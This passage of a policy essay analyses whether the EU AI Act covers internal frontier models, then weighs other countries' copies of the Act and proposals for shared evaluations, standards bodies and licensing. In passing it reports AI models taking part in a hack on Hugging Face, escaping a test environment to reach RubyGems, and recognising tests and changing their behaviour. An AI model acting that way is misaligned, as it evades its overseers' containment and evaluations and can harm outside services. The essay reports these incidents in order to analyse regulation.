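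The Commission told Tech Policy Press that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement, as Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. The Act's text gives this broad reading some support. Article 55 mentions risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, and a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can happen before release.

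A recital also suggests some internal use counts as placing a model on the market. It excludes a company's own model only if the company uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. If OpenAI used an unreleased model to write much of the code for ChatGPT, a lawyer could argue the model was essential to a product. Andrš warns companies not to assume that a model falls outside the Act because it stays in-house.

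The argument against the Commission starts from the view that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as "placing on the market". Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels quoted by Soares, describes it this way. The territorial scope set in Article 2 covers providers who place general-purpose models on the market in the EU. A research model that runs only on a company's computers in California, and that no European can use, has not obviously been placed on that market. Recitals help to interpret the law, but they can't extend it.

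The Commission's life-cycle argument also works best for a model that the provider eventually sells. The provider knows it will have to account for that model's risks, so it makes sense to begin during training. If a model never reaches the market, the duties may never begin. Some of the AI Office's strongest powers are also poorly suited to such a model, because the Office can't withdraw or recall something that was never on sale.

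The Hugging Face incident may not force the Commission to settle the question. One of the models involved was Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, which AI Accountability Lab lists among the models that need an EU summary. The Commission could therefore argue that OpenAI failed to manage the risks of a model it was already selling, a much stronger case than one about the research model alone. Bloomberg's sources, as reported by Stanciuc, said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. In October, legal experts had doubted that the Act covered such research.

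OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act, according to Euractiv, but did not report an incident in May in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Soares writes that the Act required OpenAI to report the May incident and that the Commission has acknowledged the report is missing. If the Commission pursues the matter, OpenAI could invoke the research exemption, and the Court of Justice might eventually have to interpret Article 2(8).

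California's law is clearer on this point. SB 53 requires the largest developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and to send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's emergency services office, normally every three months. If OpenAI or Anthropic tightened its internal controls in 2026, California's law gave it a legal reason to do so, however the EU's law is interpreted.

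If Article 2(8) exempts models used only inside a company, a developer could keep its most capable model in-house without EU oversight, use it to develop the next one, and sell Europeans only a weaker version. If the Act does cover such models, EU officials could supervise research in California on a model with no European users, which American companies and their government would probably resist.

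It would also change practice well beyond Europe, because a company can't easily run separate European and American versions of the same internal test. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher on the study of training-data summaries, suggested to Tech Policy Press that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until its provider fixes the safety problems. If the AI Office could impose this restriction on models still in testing, it would protect organisations in every country those models might otherwise reach.

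## Copied AI laws and proposals for worldwide safety standards

A company with no business in Europe would have to follow rules like the AI Act's only if its own government passed a similar law. Some governments passed laws similar to the GDPR, and Crum cites California's 2018 privacy act and Brazil's 2020 data protection law as laws it inspired. Fewer have copied the AI Act, and most of those have left out its strictest parts.

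### Which countries have copied the Act

| Country | Law or bill | Latest known status | Main difference from the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Passed in December 2024, in force since January 2026 | No compulsory outside audit, low fines |
| Peru | Two AI laws | Passed; 17 more bills by 2025 | Weak oversight |
| Brazil | Bill that sorts AI systems by risk | Senate approved it in December 2024; before the lower house in 2025 | Softer duties for some high-risk systems |
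| Canada | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Lapsed in January 2025 | Never became law |
| Norway | The AI Act itself | Preparing to adopt it in 2025 | None intended |

A survey by Anda Bologa of CEPA, a Washington think tank, found that the UK, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and Singapore preferred lighter rules. Norway's case is weak evidence of the EU AI Act's appeal, because the country belongs to the European Economic Area and has agreed to adopt most single-market law. Vietnam and Kazakhstan passed general AI laws in late 2025 that, like the EU Act, sort systems by risk, though a government could arrive at that idea independently.

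South Korea is the largest economy outside Europe with such a law. Developers of "high-impact" systems, roughly the EU's high-risk class, file a risk review with the science ministry, and outside certification is optional. Officials mostly act after a product is on sale, and they can order changes or impose a fine of up to 30 million won, about €21,000. In the first section's invented example, real compliance cost a firm €3 million a year. The Korean fine would be too small to make that firm comply even if it were certain to be caught, so the law's effect depends on whether officials order changes.

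Canada has given up on a general AI law for now. *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* (da Mota, Hall and Osborne, 2025) reports that the country's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in June 2025 that Canada would not pursue comprehensive regulation alone. A narrower bill would give AI chatbot services a duty to act responsibly, according to the unofficial AI Governance Tracker. Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks* describes the strategy Canada published in June 2026 as a middle way between the EU and American approaches.

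Bologa blames the Act's complexity and the cost of complying before launch. Crum adds that it contains few concrete rules to copy. The bans and the duty to disclose chatbots are easy to copy, but 44 of the 113 articles concern high-risk systems, and those articles leave much of the detail to standards bodies and regulators. A country that copied them would need similar institutions. It also could not yet learn from Europe's experience, because the EU's high-risk duties do not start until December 2027.

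Bologa expected that a scandal might lead governments to return to the Act as a ready-made text to copy. The hacks by AI models in the summer of 2026 tested this idea, and so far governments have responded mainly by asking for international testing.

### Can copying the Act weaken protection?

Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, argue that the Act could spread and still undermine the values it is meant to protect. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it wrote the Act under its power to regulate the single market and borrowed the methods of product safety law, which treats risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. That formula works better for a machine that might crush a worker's hand than for discrimination, which is hard to measure and can build up from many small harms. If 100 employers use the same hiring tool and it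 wrongly rejects the same applicant each time, an assessment of any one employer would find a minor problem, but the applicant can't get a job at any of them.

The Act also states many requirements in general terms, so AI providers and private standards bodies decide what they mean in practice. Almada and Radu expect people abroad to trust products that meet European standards and assume these products protect their rights. Developers would then neglect whatever the standards do not measure. Most governments could write broader laws because they do not share the EU's legal limits, but those short of technical staff might copy the Act anyway.

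Almada and Radu were also worried about a treaty on AI and human rights that the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 countries, was then drafting. The treaty's principles would apply to every AI system within its scope, not only high-risk ones. The EU was pressing the other negotiators to bring the treaty closer to the Act, which would have left countries with less of an alternative.

This argument is convincing about false reassurance, but a country loses protection by copying the Act only if it would otherwise have had a better law. Countries have copied the Act only to a limited extent so far, so the legal side of the problem is smaller than Almada and Radu feared. South Korea left out most of the product-safety checks, and Switzerland has chosen to implement the Council of Europe treaty instead of the Act. The final Act also requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the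 effects on fundamental rights before they start using the systems. The Commission is consulting on a template for these assessments, according to Uuk.

### Learning instead of copying

Crum thinks the Act's influence will look more like "experimentalist governance", a theory that Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin developed. In this theory, several governments share a broad goal, such as safe AI, but do not know which rules will achieve it. Each tries its own approach, watches the others' results and borrows what works. The rules may converge over time, or stay different where countries' circumstances differ.

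The Act contains two such experiments. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, while the AI Office supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU. Crum suggests that one approach may eventually dominate. Controlling the models well could remove many risks from the products built on them, or regulators could focus on the products and leave model providers to adapt.

Governments can learn from one another only if their results are comparable. California requires developers to publish their safety frameworks, and the EU's Code of Practice usually does not. To find out whether publication makes models safer, officials would have to count incidents the same way and know how thoroughly each company had tested its models. Learning by trial and error also works only if the errors are survivable, so it suits a rule on chatbot labels better than one on models that could help someone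 make a biological weapon.

### Technical standards

Two families of technical standards could give companies a common text. The first comes from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, where experts sent by national standards bodies write voluntary standards. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work, and private auditors certify companies against it. A company that chooses not to follow it loses only the certificate and any customers who insist on one. The standard covers a company's procedures and sets no limit on what a model may do, so a certified developer can still release a dangerous model.

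The second family consists of standards that CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, are writing for the AI Act's requirements on high-risk systems. Once the Commission accepts a standard, authorities presume that a system built to it meets the corresponding legal requirement. Vendors that don't use the standard must prove compliance another way. Vendors usually assess their own systems, but some products, including most AI medical devices, need an outside assessment.

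Christoph (2026) notes in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* that this work mainly concerns high-risk systems, not general-purpose models, and was due for publication by late 2026. Christoph wants the final texts to refer to equivalents elsewhere, such as the risk framework of the American standards agency NIST. A vendor in Singapore could then see which of its existing records would also satisfy a European customer.

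### Shared evaluations and recognition

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the nearest thing to a common testing programme for the most capable models. It links government AI safety institutes and similar bodies, and in February 2026 its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. The network works on methods of measurement but can't compel a developer to hand over a model, so a company can refuse without consequence unless a national law requires the test.

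Different methods can make the same model look safe in one report and dangerous in another. Suppose testers in Tokyo find that a model gives useful help with a toxin in 2% of attempts, and testers in London find 30%. The Tokyo team may have tested the public chat service, whose filters block most such requests, while the London team tested the model without them. Under Christoph's proposal, the institutes could still use different tests, but every report would state the model version, the access the testers had, how they tried to draw out dangerous abilities, their statistical methods and the hazards they covered.

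Under Christoph's plan, officials in Ottawa could read a report written for the AI Office and decide whether it met Canada's own threshold. This falls short of mutual recognition, in which one regulator accepts another's conclusion. A company that refused to use the common format would have to prepare separate evidence for each regulator.

Regulators could save a lot of money by sharing evaluations. Suppose an evaluation costs €2 million and each regulator spends €100,000 reading the report. Five separate evaluations would cost €10 million, while one shared evaluation would cost €2.5 million including the five reviews. But if the shared evaluation is wrong, every regulator relies on the same mistake. If each evaluation has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability, and the chances are independent, all five would miss it only 0.03% of the time. Evaluators use similar methods and would often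 miss the same thing, so repeating the work helps less than this. Two evaluations by teams with different methods might be a sensible compromise. Inspectors from several countries had found Synapse, the Indian laboratory, compliant before Spanish inspectors reported duplicated results.

Christoph identifies a shortage of qualified evaluators as another obstacle. Countries with their own AI industries also have less reason to join, since they may prefer to build up domestic testers even at a higher cost.

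### An international body

Canada has proposed a "technology stability board". According to The Canadian Press's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026), Solomon said the board would evaluate models before release, while Prime Minister Mark Carney compared it to the Financial Stability Board. These are rather different ideas, because the Financial Stability Board coordinates national financial authorities and makes recommendations but does not examine banks, and its members are not legally bound to follow its advice. A board that tested models itself would need access to unreleased models and some government willing to block a release. On 3 December 2026, Solomon said the need for the board was urgent, according to Karadeglija's *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (2026).

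An AI version of ICH would give companies a formal role in drafting the standards. Regulators would adopt the text and enforce it under national law, so a company that refused to comply would risk a fine or the loss of a market only where national law allowed those penalties.

Licensing would be the strictest option. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called for a licensing regime for advanced models in an interview with The Logic (*Bengio backs creation of Canadian AI safety institute*). A company without a licence could not legally do what the licence covered, such as selling or training a model. Governments would probably need a treaty to make licences binding worldwide. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework convention, a kind of treaty that usually sets general aims and leaves details to later agreements.

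| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who checks | What a firm loses by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO standards | National standards bodies' experts | Private auditors | A certificate and perhaps some customers |
| CEN-CENELEC standards | European standards organisations | Usually the provider, sometimes an outside body | The easiest way to prove compliance |
| Shared evaluations | Safety institutes, for methods | Institutes or outside evaluators | Nothing, unless a law requires the test |
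| Common report format or mutual recognition | Regulators together | Evaluators, with regulators reading their reports | Savings from testing once |
| Technology stability board | Undecided | The board, in Solomon's version | Undecided |
| ICH-like body | Regulators and companies | National regulators | Market access, where national law says so |
| Licensing | The licensing authority | The same authority or its inspectors | The right to sell or train a model |

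### The search for a global agreement

In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The United States was rejecting any push for regulation at the time (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026), and President Trump had dismissed existential risks from AI as a "hoax" (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026). A week later, *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (Euronews, 2026) described a rival American approach.

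The EU renewed its efforts after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees Congress as a possible partner for talks on global rules but expects slow progress. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, is pursuing an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

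The election probably improves the prospects of an American law more than those of a treaty, because Trump's administration negotiates with other countries. Congress can write testing requirements, though Trump could veto them. A treaty without China would also leave out developers of some of the best open-weight models, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that the American and Chinese governments are moving further apart.

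A smaller group has gone ahead without either country. On 9 November, six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups signed the Paris Call (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the first signatories, but Google, Meta and xAI were not. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating models and agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format.

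In the declaration, the companies also committed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation. This could matter in the EU, where the AI Office has legal powers, but it adds little in a country whose government has set no standard. The declaration includes no penalty, so a company that breaks the commitment would mainly damage its reputation.

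### How far the comparison with medicines holds

A sponsor follows Good Clinical Practice largely because regulators can reject its data and keep the drug off the market. The AI Act gives no regulator a similar power to block the release of a general-purpose model. The provider tests the model, releases it and answers to the AI Office, which can later restrict or recall it. Mandatory testing would not close this gap unless an authority could also block release after a bad result.

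That authority would need to know what counts as a bad result. For generic tablets, regulators have agreed to measure blood levels and accept a range of 80% to 125%. Christoph says methods for evaluating AI models are advancing faster than the standards that would make their results comparable. Some AI models can also recognise a test and change their behaviour, which a tablet cannot do. Still, regulators did not always have a shared criterion for generics, and AI evaluators could start with a few dangers that are easier to measure, such as a model's ability to break into a standard set of computer systems.

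Inspection may be one of the stronger parts of the comparison between AI development and clinical trials. AI developers can log every training run and test automatically, perhaps more completely than a hospital can record a patient's care. But the developer often controls every copy of those logs, whereas a trial inspector can check the sponsor's database against charts that the hospital keeps. An AI rule could create a similar check by requiring outside evaluators to keep their own copies of the results.

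Models also change more often than medicines do. A provider may update a model several times a year, and a customer can give an unchanged model new abilities by connecting it to other software. A test result from March may be a poor guide to the product on sale in June. Medicines change too, as manufacturers alter their factories and ingredients and update flu vaccines to match the virus. Drug regulators ask for evidence in proportion to the change, and AI regulators could do the same if providers reported updates honestly.

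The comparison between drugs and AI is weakest on where harm occurs. If one country approves a bad heart drug, its own patients suffer most, and other countries can protect theirs by refusing to approve it. An AI agent can attack computers in a country where nobody has bought the model. Virkkunen has warned that incidents such as the Hugging Face hack often cross borders. ICH could therefore begin with three regions and still protect people there, whereas an AI agreement among a few governments would leave their people exposed to developers elsewhere.

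AI models can also cause harm before they are sold. OpenAI's internal research model took part in the Hugging Face attack, and losing access to a market is a weak threat when a developer never meant to release the model. Under medicines law, the FDA can put an American trial on hold before the first volunteer receives the drug. An AI regulator could similarly review a developer's safeguards before the developer gives a new model internet access or lets it run unsupervised. But the regulator would need legal power over the laboratory, which the EU may not have in California.

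Christoph still considers the regulation of medicines a useful model for learning from failures. Drug and aviation regulators use databases of incidents to improve their tests, and AI regulators could do the same with reports of hacks or dangerous answers. For example, if five countries recorded that models had escaped from test environments through the same kind of software, evaluators everywhere could test for that weakness. The countries would not need to agree on when a model is safe enough to release.

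A full AI equivalent of ICH would be harder to build. ICH's founding regulators could already keep a drug off the market when they began writing shared guidelines, so companies had a strong reason to follow them. No US federal law requires companies to get approval before releasing an AI model. Until one does, American officials could help write a common standard but would have little power to enforce it at home, where many of the leading developers are based.
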